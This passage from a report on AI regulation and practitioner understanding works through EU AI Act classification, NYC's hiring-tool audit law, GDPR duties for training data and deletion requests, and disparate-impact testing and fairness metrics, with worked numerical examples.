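| Is it a safety component? | Yes, because passengers may get hurt if it misses a fight | No, because the train runs just as safely without it |
| Does product law require an outside assessment? | Yes, because an outside body assesses trains before they enter service | No, because the operator adds the software to cameras on trains already in use |
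| Is it emotion recognition, a listed high-risk use? | Yes, because it infers aggression from body movements | No, because it detects blows and not feelings |

The second engineer is right about the banned practice. Face recognition for police would be a different system with a different purpose, so the first engineer made the same mistake as the participants who judged imagined misuse.

The term "safety component" is harder to apply. The Act's 2024 definition covers a component that fulfils a safety function for a product, and also one whose failure endangers people or property. The first engineer can argue that a failure of the software would endanger people. The second engineer can reply that the danger comes from the passengers and exists with or without the software. Schnitzer and colleagues note that there were no legal precedents for such cases, so neither engineer has misread the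 rule.

The outside assessment depends on rail law. Annex I of the 2024 text has two parts, and rail law is in the part where the AI Act works mainly through the sector's own rules. So even if the software is a safety component and needs an outside assessment, most of the resulting duties would come from rail law. Engineers are unlikely to learn this from a questionnaire, which is a good reason to ask a specialist.

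Whether the software counts as an emotion recognition system may depend on how the provider advertises it. According to the Act's preamble, detecting gestures or movements is not emotion recognition unless the system uses them to infer emotions. As described, the software falls outside the definition. But the definition also covers inferring intentions, and a system's intended purpose includes what the provider promises in its advertising. If the provider advertises that the product "spots aggressive intent before violence begins", the software may become high-risk, and the operator may have to inform passengers about it.

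The same software could fall into any class from minimal risk to prohibited, depending on these answers. A manager reviewing the classification should therefore ask for the written intended purpose and the reason behind each answer, because the final class alone would not show that somebody had a police camera in mind.

### A compute threshold that the Act does not contain

General-purpose AI models have a separate classification, which Schnitzer and colleagues left out of their tool. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a model card on Hugging Face whose author got this classification wrong. The author wrote that the model is not a general-purpose AI model because the Act's threshold "targets models trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs" (arithmetic operations). The Act's definition contains no such number. It comes from Commission guidelines, which offer it as an indication and are not legally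 binding.

The Act's definition, quoted in a guide by the law firm Matheson (2026), covers a model, typically trained on a large amount of data, that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A developer therefore has to consider what the model can do. Compute is only a convenient proxy for the model's abilities, which tend to be broader in models that have had more training.

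The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter and token, counts roughly two for processing the token and four for learning from it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the estimate falls on either side of the Commission's figure depending on the amount of training data:

With 2 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

With 3 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.26 × 10²³

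The model crosses the threshold at about 2.4 trillion tokens. Its abilities barely change at that point, and versions just below and just above it would probably handle much the same tasks. It would be odd for the law's definition to cover only one of them, which is a good reason to treat the threshold as a guide.

If a model takes fewer than 10²³ operations to train, its developer has some reason to expect that the Commission will not treat it as general-purpose. The Commission still might, and a court could look at the model's abilities and decide that it is general-purpose. Conversely, a model that only transcribes speech could take more than 10²³ operations to train and still lack the generality that the definition requires.

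A developer who correctly decides that a model is not general-purpose avoids only the duties for general-purpose models. As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out, other duties can arise from how people use the model. If a company builds the smaller 7-billion-parameter model into a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool is high-risk regardless of the token count. If the model powers a customer service chatbot, the chatbot must identify itself as AI. Copyright and data protection law have no compute threshold.

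Readers can often spot this mistake on a model card because the author gives a compute figure without describing what the model can do. A more accurate card would say that the estimated training compute is 8.4 × 10²² operations, that this is below the Commission's indicative figure of 10²³, and that particular uses of the model may still create duties. Readers should also check that the author has not confused 10²³ with 10²⁵, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

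### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated employment decision tools, which employers use to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers early screening as well as the final decision, but not searches of a CV database for people who have not applied. The employer is responsible for the audit, even if a vendor built the tool.

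The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the law covers an employer that gives the tool's CV score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. It does not cover an employer that buys the same tool but gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, so the vendor's engineers cannot tell from the code which customers need an audit.

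Very few employers have published an audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits up to early November 2024. They could find audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies had applicant tracking software, but much of that software may do nothing that the law covers.

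A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues list several possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may be waiting for an auditor, may have put the report where nobody can find it, or may have kept the results private to avoid legal trouble. Only some of these explanations involve a misunderstanding, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

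Employers also have reasons to read the scope narrowly. The law firm Fisher Phillips states that employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. An employer outside the law does not have to pay for an audit or publish figures that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that fully understands the law may therefore arrange its hiring process to avoid it, and better training would not change that.

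For the first two years, employers that misjudged whether the law applied to them were unlikely to hear about it from the city. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department in charge. The potential problems all concern companies that had published audits, so they are weak evidence about employers that decided the law did not cover them.

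The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale warned companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement by the department, which has gained staff and a research and analytics division. The firm advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools.

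An inventory helps only if it records how recruiters use each tool. An employer that claims its managers make the decisions can check its hiring records to see how often they interviewed candidates the tool had ranked low. If they almost never did, the score may have outweighed everything else, regardless of the written policy.

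## Using personal data to build a model

A team that knows which laws cover its system still has to decide what data it may train on. If the data relates to identifiable people, the GDPR applies. It covers almost anything a team can do with such data, including storing it, so an engineer who downloads a customer file just to look at it needs a lawful basis.

Most European developers in recent studies have heard of the GDPR. They have more trouble applying it once a pipeline (the programs that turn raw data into a trained model) has spread the data across copies, calculated values and model weights.

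### Five duties applied to one training set

Suppose an online shop wants to train a support chatbot on three years of conversations with its customers. Consent could serve as the lawful basis, but companies that train models often rely on legitimate interest. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for consultation. Under the draft, a company that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions. It must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that interest, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it.

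The guidelines concern data scraped from websites, but the conditions come from the GDPR itself and apply to the shop too. An engineer who believes that training always requires consent, or that public web pages can be used without restriction, is therefore mistaken about a clear rule. It is less clear how the weighing of interests comes out for the shop, and two lawyers could disagree about it.

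Purpose limitation allows personal data to be reused only for purposes compatible with the original one. A shop that trains a chatbot on customer conversations is reusing messages that people sent to get a refund or find a parcel. It has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what customers would expect, how sensitive the conversations are and how the training could affect the people in them. A chatbot that answers the same kinds of questions is easier to justify than a model that predicts which customers will accept a higher price.

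Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, the shop may use only the personal data its purpose requires. Engineers often judge a variable instead by how much it improves predictions, according to Wang and colleagues. A chatbot can learn to explain refunds without customers' names, so the shop should remove the names even if the model would train well with them. The EDPB suggests setting precise criteria before collecting data, filtering out data with a recognisable format (such as phone numbers) and using synthetic data where feasible.

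Lawyers and engineers also understand accuracy differently. In interviews for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) found that legal teams ask whether each person's record is correct, while engineers look for statistical patterns in transformed data. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, about two thirds of respondents said they fill in missing values. A common method is to insert the average, which can help a model. But if the shop writes an average age into a real customer's record, the record may then contain a false statement about that person.

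Finally, customers can ask the shop to erase their data, though this right has limits. For example, the shop can keep an invoice that tax law requires. Where the right applies, the shop normally has one month to act. If the shop relies on legitimate interest, a customer can also object to the training, and the shop must stop using that customer's data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

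### When the model itself contains personal data

Deleting a conversation from the training set doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word, so the model's output may still include what the customer wrote.

European authorities have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores none, because it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of text. The EDPB took a more cautious position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident.

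Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get personal data from it. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous should be able to show how they tested it. For example, they could try to make it repeat training text, or try to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

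An engineer who says that a model cannot contain personal data because it is "only numbers" therefore has a weak argument. It is often uncertain whether a particular model is anonymous. If it isn't, the company needs a lawful basis to keep and run it, and people's data protection rights extend to it. If the company trained the model unlawfully, an authority may order it to delete part of the dataset or, in some cases, the model itself. Under the opinion, a company that deploys someone else's model should also make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully.

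### What the EU may change

The Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026 has a companion proposal that would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions must then agree on a final text.

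A proposed Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. Many companies already do this, although its legality has been disputed. People would keep the right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Council also wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow, and to allow some sensitive data in model training with safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

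Critics and supporters disagree about how much protection would remain. *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, argues that the text would in effect weigh the interests in companies' favour before anyone had looked at the case. The group adds that the safeguards in the text already apply to any use of personal data. However, the proposed article refers to the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interest, which includes weighing the interests, so a court might still require that weighing.

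None of this has changed what a team may do in December 2026. An engineer who read in October that Europe had "allowed AI training" and then skipped the weighing of interests would be treating a proposal as law.

### What developers knew in 2020 and 2021

Early interview studies found that many developers didn't know the GDPR or equated it with security. For *Why are Developers Struggling to Put GDPR into Practice*, Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2020) interviewed six developers. Five did not know the regulation, although three of the six came from Europe. All six could name ways to keep data secure, such as encryption. Four lacked techniques for other principles, most often the limits on how long a company stores data and what it uses the data for.

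In *I'm all Ears!*, Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2021) analysed interviews with 20 developers about designing an app for online medical consultations. Seventeen did not know the GDPR. The three who did were the only Europeans, so the result mostly describes developers elsewhere, some of whom may never have built anything the GDPR covers. Even those three had difficulty with some of its principles.

The participants again found security easy, and almost all of them suggested techniques such as encryption. Nine had no idea how to limit data storage, and eight had no idea how to limit the purposes data is used for. When the interviewer asked about purpose limitation, another eight said they had already answered when they described techniques for lawfulness and transparency. An engineer who confuses purpose limitation with transparency may think that telling customers about a new use of their data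 is enough to make it lawful.

Alhazmi and Arachchilage partly treated accuracy as security in their own study. They tested the accuracy principle by asking participants how they would approve new users and stop unauthorised people from tampering with records. An app that did both well could still hold a patient's old address.

Evidence from European companies is somewhat better. *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 201 papers, news articles and other sources, including an early 2020 survey of businesses in eight EU countries. Only about 50% to 65% of the survey's participants correctly answered questions about the rights to access, erasure and objection. If the questions had only two possible answers, guessing would have produced about 50%. About 91% of the companies had held at least one GDPR training session, but most had held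 only one.

Practitioners were more confident than these scores would justify. In a separate survey that Potter and colleagues cite, more than 80% of practitioners believed their organisation mostly or fully complied with the GDPR, and some who claimed full compliance became less sure when asked about specific duties. The review also includes an interview study on machine learning in which many practitioners had never considered what a deletion request would mean for a trained model.

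Guidance has improved since then. In 2020, a developer who asked whether the right to erasure extends to a trained model would have found no common European answer. Developers can now consult the EDPB's opinion on models and its draft guidance on scraping. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has added *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which draws on five years of supervising AI and has chapters on lawful basis, the right to object and data minimisation.

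Awareness has probably improved too, but the studies don't measure by how much. Many of the people Wang and Groth interviewed in 2025 described the GDPR as a routine part of their work, but their knowledge of the AI Act varied more. The researchers looked for people with some compliance experience, so their participants probably knew more than the average developer.

### The Amsterdam interviews

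Wang and Groth, of the University of Amsterdam, interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU for about an hour each between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, retail and health, and four had legal or compliance roles in the audit industry. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and at events, and stopped when further interviews produced no new themes.

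Participants discussed a real data problem that had come to light because of a compliance risk, then responded to three hypothetical situations: a deployed model that performs worse for one group of people, a dataset of unclear origin, and a regulator who asks for evidence about training data. The interviewers asked what each team would realistically do and said they were not looking for a perfect answer.

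This wording made it easier for participants to admit to shortcuts, but the researchers could not use the answers to assess anyone's legal knowledge. Wang and Groth conclude that practitioners "understand regulatory expectations", but the interviews cannot show this, because a participant can describe a sensible process for checking a dataset and still choose the wrong lawful basis for using it.

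Participants repeatedly said they could not reliably carry a deletion request through the whole pipeline. A team could remove a person's record from the main table, but traces remained in old datasets, temporary extracts and derived features (values calculated from the raw data as input for a model). A data scientist working on fraud prediction asked how to remove someone from past training data when retraining was "expensive or infeasible". Finding the data was also hard. A participant at a bank joked that tracing one dataset from its source to the final model would mean having to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools".

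These participants knew that deletion should go further than their systems allowed. Better legal training would help them little, because they have no record of where each person's data went. The practitioners in the earlier study who had never thought about erasure in models do need that training.

Responses to the scenario about a dataset of unclear origin showed that people can understand a rule and still break it. The third-party dataset could make a model more accurate, but nobody knows how its creators collected the data or for what purpose, and management wants to use it quickly. Several participants said they would block it until they knew the lawful basis. Others admitted that they sometimes give in to pressure to deliver. An engineer at a retailer said they might run experiments "just to see if it helps", while knowing that this would not comply with the GDPR.

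An experiment of this kind already counts as processing if the dataset contains personal data. The scenario doesn't specify whether it does, so some participants may have pictured customer records and others weather measurements. A better test would describe two datasets with equally poor documentation, only one of which contains names, and measure whether participants treat them differently.

Teams can also change their legal position by editing a model they already run. Several participants said that adding a feature from a new source, or using a longer history, could bring in data with a different lawful basis or storage limit. Suppose the shop has a model that predicts late deliveries, and an engineer adds customers' phone locations to it. The customers consented to the shop using their locations to show them the nearest branch, not to predict deliveries, so the shop needs to establish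 a lawful basis for the new use. If the engineer also extends the order history from one year to four, the model may depend on records that the shop should have deleted after two years.

Each change may take a single line of code. The participants' tools recorded that the model had changed but not the legal consequences. A compliance specialist said some teams considered themselves "free to do whatever we want" between a first legal approval and the next major review. A reviewer can catch such changes by comparing the feature lists of two versions and asking, for each new feature, where the data came from, what people were told when it was collected and when the company has to delete it.

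The study gives no counts for most of these findings, and the researchers could not check participants' accounts against their companies' systems. The interviews are good evidence that such problems occur, but not of how common they are. Participants also described unclear boundaries with legal teams and struggled to produce complete evidence for an audit.

### The survey of 185 practitioners

The companion survey by Wang and colleagues covers more people in less depth. The researchers ran it in November 2024, before the interviews. They sent a link to contacts in more than 50 organisations, asked them to pass it on, and posted it in online communities. Of the 250 people who started, 185 finished and passed the checks for rushed or automated answers. They came from 24 EU countries.

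Of these, 148 worked on teams that process personal data, and they ticked the data protection topics they were familiar with from a list. The most familiar was consent management (57%), followed by integrity and confidentiality, the GDPR's term for security (53%). Half were familiar with privacy-enhancing technologies, such as anonymisation. The question about responsibility went only to people familiar with at least one topic. Since 127 people received it, about one in seven of the 148 seem to have recognised nothing on the list.

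These figures measure only awareness. Someone who ticks "consent management" may know how to build a consent form but wrongly believe that the GDPR requires consent for every use of personal data. The researchers avoided mentioning compliance duties in the section on daily practice to encourage truthful answers.

In the survey, the most common reason for fixing data problems was the effect on model performance, which 68% of respondents chose. Data privacy was an unsolved problem for 37%. Respondents who used privacy-enhancing technologies were more likely to report privacy problems, with a correlation of about 0.53. Wang and colleagues point out that teams may adopt these technologies because they already have privacy problems, so the correlation doesn't show that the technologies fail. It does suggest that installing one seldom fully solves a team's privacy problems.

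### Privacy work in AI product teams

Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners who develop consumer AI products about how they understand privacy. They report that privacy regulations and company policies largely defined the participants' privacy work, and that participants had little motivation to do more than these required. Few knew about privacy harms specific to AI. For example, a team might ask for consent to store photos without considering that its model could infer a person's health from them.

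A related paper, *Privy* (2025), cites research in which engineers mostly carry out decisions made by legal or compliance teams. These engineers may follow an instruction correctly without knowing the reason for it, and so may not notice when a new feature makes the instruction outdated.

The 25 European developers interviewed for *We are not Future-ready* (2025) disagreed about which privacy risks of AI matter most. They knew of technical protections but said companies rarely used them. Neither of the two interview studies tested whether people could apply the GDPR to a real case.

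There is little research on teams that build products on top of language models. Of the 14 people in the Amsterdam interviews, only two had generative AI or language models in their job descriptions. Such teams usually have no control over the original training data, but they handle personal data in the prompts they send to another company's model, in the logs they keep and in the documents that a chatbot searches. Researchers have largely not studied whether these teams recognise all of this as personal data.

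### One deletion request, step by step

Suppose the shop has built its chatbot, and a customer asks the shop to erase everything it holds about her. In one conversation with the chatbot, she gave her home address and said she was returning a mattress because of a back injury. The shop has no legal reason to keep the conversation. The engineer handling the request could stop too early at any of eight places.

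| Where her data are | Why the engineer may think the job is done | What the law may still require | How clear is the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | A "deleted" flag hides her account | Removing the data, because hidden data still exist | Clear |
| Backups | New backups will overwrite the old ones | Making sure that a restored backup doesn't bring her back | Clear in principle, less so on timing |
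| A file on an analyst's laptop | Nobody remembers it | The same as for the database | Clear |
| Derived features, such as "four complaints this year" | The table has a customer number and no name | Removing the row if the shop can still link the number to her | Mostly clear |
| The chatbot's search index | The original conversation is gone | Removing the copy, which the chatbot could still quote | Clear |
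| A saved version of the training set | The team keeps old versions unchanged to reproduce results | Removing her conversation from each version | Mostly clear |
| An outside firm that labelled the conversations | The shop has cleaned its own systems | Making sure that the firm deletes its copy too | Clear |
| The trained model | It contains only weights | Possibly retraining, depending on whether someone could get her data out | Unclear |

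Potter and colleagues describe how deleted data can reappear when a company restores an old backup. The shop can prevent this by keeping a short list of the customer numbers whose data it has erased and deleting that data again after every restoration.

The model is the hardest case. If the shop can show that nobody is reasonably likely to get the customer's data out of it, the model is anonymous with respect to her and the shop doesn't have to change it. If the chatbot repeats her address when someone types the start of her conversation, the shop cannot credibly say that it has erased her data. A filter that blocks the address in the chatbot's answers lowers the risk, but the information stays in the weights. Retraining the model without her conversation removes it, but this may be too expensive for a large model. Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which is meant to remove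 the influence of particular examples without full retraining, but it is difficult to prove that it has worked.

The shop could have avoided most of this by removing names, addresses and health details before training. The deletion request would then probably have affected only the training set, because the model would have contained little information about her. Engineers who see data minimisation as a loss of useful data may change their minds once they have to plan for deletion.

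A team can test its deletion process with an invented customer. Before training, it adds a conversation containing a made-up name and an unusual sentence. Later it submits a deletion request for that customer, waits until the process reports success, and searches every system in the table for the sentence. It also prompts the model with the first half of the sentence. If the model completes it, the deletion has failed. If it doesn't, the deletion may still have failed, because a different prompt might produce the sentence.

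## Testing a model for discrimination

A team that has lawfully trained a model still has to find out whether the model discriminates. Practitioners often test for this with a fairness metric, a number that compares a model's results between groups. A common one in hiring is the ratio of selection rates. If a model shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. A court would also want to know why the model shortlists fewer women, whether the employer has a good reason for using the model, and whether an alternative would have worked just as well.

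### How the law tests for discrimination

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice affects groups unequally without justification. A hiring model that deducts points from women is an example of disparate treatment. A model that deducts points for gaps in employment applies the same rule to everyone, but it could have a disparate impact if it shortlists fewer women because more of them have taken time off to raise children.

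The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants disproportionately, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a claim:

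1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A fairness metric helps only with the first step, and even there it may not be enough. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery could not rely only on the racial makeup of different jobs, and had to identify the practice that caused it. If an employer uses a model to screen CVs, a written test and an interview, a gap among the people it hires doesn't show that the model caused it. The team would have to measure the gap at each stage.

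In the other steps, the employer whose model penalises employment gaps would need evidence that such gaps predict poor performance. The applicant might reply that the model works equally well without that feature. The team can check this in advance by training a second version without it and comparing the two.

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". EU directives set no numerical threshold for the disadvantage.

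| Question | US employment law | EU law | Fairness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap? | The applicant must show that a particular practice causes it | The applicant must present facts that suggest discrimination | Measures one kind of gap |
| Is there a good reason for the practice? | The employer must show it | The employer must show it | Does not measure this |
| Would something else work as well? | The applicant must show it | The employer must show that its means are necessary | Helps only if the team compares several models |

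### Where US enforcement stands in 2026

US federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact. An executive order by President Trump in April 2025 told them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. In the office's view, an employer at the second step only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office also presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.

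Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Office of Personnel Management removed the guidelines from federal hiring rules in July, it announced. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Labor Department rescinded the federal contractor rules that included the guidelines, effective 26 October (HR Daily Advisor). The EEOC itself asked the White House to review a plan to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reported.

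None of this repeals Title VII. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and state-law claims remain. Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC. Both agree that it is not a court ruling. An engineer who concludes from the headlines that nobody can sue over a hiring model's unequal results is mistaken about a clear rule.

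The law is much less clear on what a team may do after it finds a racial gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court also accepted that employers may consider fairness to all groups while they design a test. The Office of Legal Counsel now takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

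A team that wants to retrain a model to close a racial gap faces legal uncertainty and should ask a lawyer before changing the model. Removing a feature that doesn't predict job performance will be easier to defend than making a change only to reach a target ratio. The team should record the reason for the change in the change log.

### The four-fifths rule

Many developers know disparate impact as the number 0.8. The number comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule helps agencies decide which employers to examine more closely. It was never part of Title VII. The EEOC says it can issue binding regulations under that statute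 only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for turning this screening rule into a "disparate impact metric" and building it into fairness software. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. A developer who sees a function named after disparate impact may wrongly assume that a result above 0.8 means the model is legal.

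The coded version also differs from the original rule. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, whereas the metric compares a minority with the majority. Suppose a model selects 45% of white applicants, who are the majority, and 60% of Asian applicants. The metric gives 60/45 = 1.33, which looks acceptable. Under the guidelines, the ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, and the model fails the screen. Title VII also protects white applicants, so a developer who relied on the metric would miss a legally relevant gap.

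The metric also depends on which outcome the developer counts. If a model accepts 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.97, which is close to parity. But the model rejects 4% of the second group and only 1% of the first, a fourfold difference. Watkins and colleagues note that swapping "yes" and "no" generally changes the result. Developers should also be careful outside hiring, because the guidelines concern employment and give no threshold for loans or medical care.

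### Two hiring models, three different answers

A significance test estimates whether chance alone could plausibly explain a gap. For two groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, where p is the selection rate of both groups combined, a common version is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Courts often treat a z of about two or more as a sign that chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a small employer and a large one each test a hiring model:

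| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Selected from group B | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) |
| Ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 0.15 / 0.156 = about 1.0 | 0.05 / 0.00706 = about 7.1 |
| Could chance explain the gap? | Easily | Hardly |

The small employer's model would have reached exactly 0.80 if it had selected one more person from group B. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, shows that a gap at least this large would arise about half the time even if the model treated both groups alike. The large employer's model passes the four-fifths rule, but its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. It would have selected 500 more people from group B if it had selected them at group A's rate.

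Under the 1978 guidelines, a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, and a smaller one may count if it is statistically and practically significant. A program that checks only whether the ratio is below 0.8 would flag the first model and pass the second.

A high z doesn't mean that a gap is large. With the large employer's selection rates and only 200 people in each group, z would fall to about 1.0. A report should therefore give the number of people in each group as well as the rates.

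A third test, the widely used fairness metric called equal opportunity, compares the share of qualified people that the model selects from each group. Suppose that 5,000 people in group A and 4,500 in group B are qualified for the large employer's jobs, and that its model selects exactly those people. The model has selected 100% of the qualified people in both groups, so the equal-opportunity gap is zero, even though the selection ratio is still 0.90 and z is still 7.1.

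The team could equalise the selection rates by choosing 4,750 people from each group, but it would then reject 250 qualified people from group A and accept 250 unqualified people from group B. The model would select 95% of the qualified people in group A and 100% in group B, an equal-opportunity gap of five percentage points. When the groups contain different shares of qualified people, a model that selects every qualified person and no one else cannot have equal selection rates.

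If the large employer's original model came before a court, the significant gap could help an applicant with the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The employer would have a strong answer at the second step, provided that "qualified" meant able to do the job. Most training data use a less reliable measure, such as managers' past ratings. If those managers underrated people in group B, a model that reproduces their ratings perfectly also has an equal-opportunity gap of zero. A reviewer should therefore ask how the team decided who was qualified.

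### What practitioners say about fairness

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) is the first large study of how product teams deal with these questions. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. They recruited some interviewees from teams whose products had already received press coverage for unfair behaviour. Many of the people they contacted feared leaks to the press, and many declined to take part.

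Most of the practitioners Holstein and colleagues interviewed said their teams considered data collection the most important place to intervene. Researchers had concentrated on correcting models and mostly treated the training data as fixed. Teams also struggled to anticipate which groups a product might treat badly, and those building chatbots or search engines wanted ways to examine a whole system. The interviewers asked about practical needs, so the study shows little about how well people understood discrimination law. When product managers asked what "fairness" meant, the interviewers gave a broad definition based on undesirable differences in performance between groups.

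Six years later, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average and followed 15 open questions. Participants had six months to 18 years of experience. The invitations didn't mention fairness, so the study was less likely to attract only people who already cared about it.

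Most participants initially confused fairness with accuracy or robustness. Twelve described fairness in terms of data quality, ten in terms of how the model behaves and four as an ethical or operational matter, with some giving more than one answer. Some had noticed serious problems in their own work. For example, an engineer in Ecuador said that a system trained on US data did not recognise people with dark skin well.

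Few of the 26 participants measured fairness directly. According to the paper's main text, three used explicit fairness metrics, 12 had limited or no evaluation, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. The paper's summary table gives these counts as two, eight and 16. Sixteen participants left fairness out of decisions when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines, so a missing fairness test doesn't always mean that the team misunderstood something.

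Participants' answers about fairness became more sophisticated during the interviews, but the later answers may partly repeat what the interviewers had told them. The interviewers gave a definition and examples to people who did not know the concept, including one who said it was the "first time I hear about fairness". Some participants also worked on remote sensing or wireless communication, where a system may make no decisions about people. A team that forecasts traffic without a fairness metric hasn't necessarily neglected a legal duty.

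### Four recurring mistakes

**Using overall accuracy as a proxy for fairness.** One researcher told Boufaied and colleagues that a model trained on a Covid-19 dataset is fair if its accuracy is above 80%. Suppose a model assesses 900 people from one group with 95% accuracy and 100 people from another with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, above the researcher's threshold, but it is wrong about two in five people in the smaller group.

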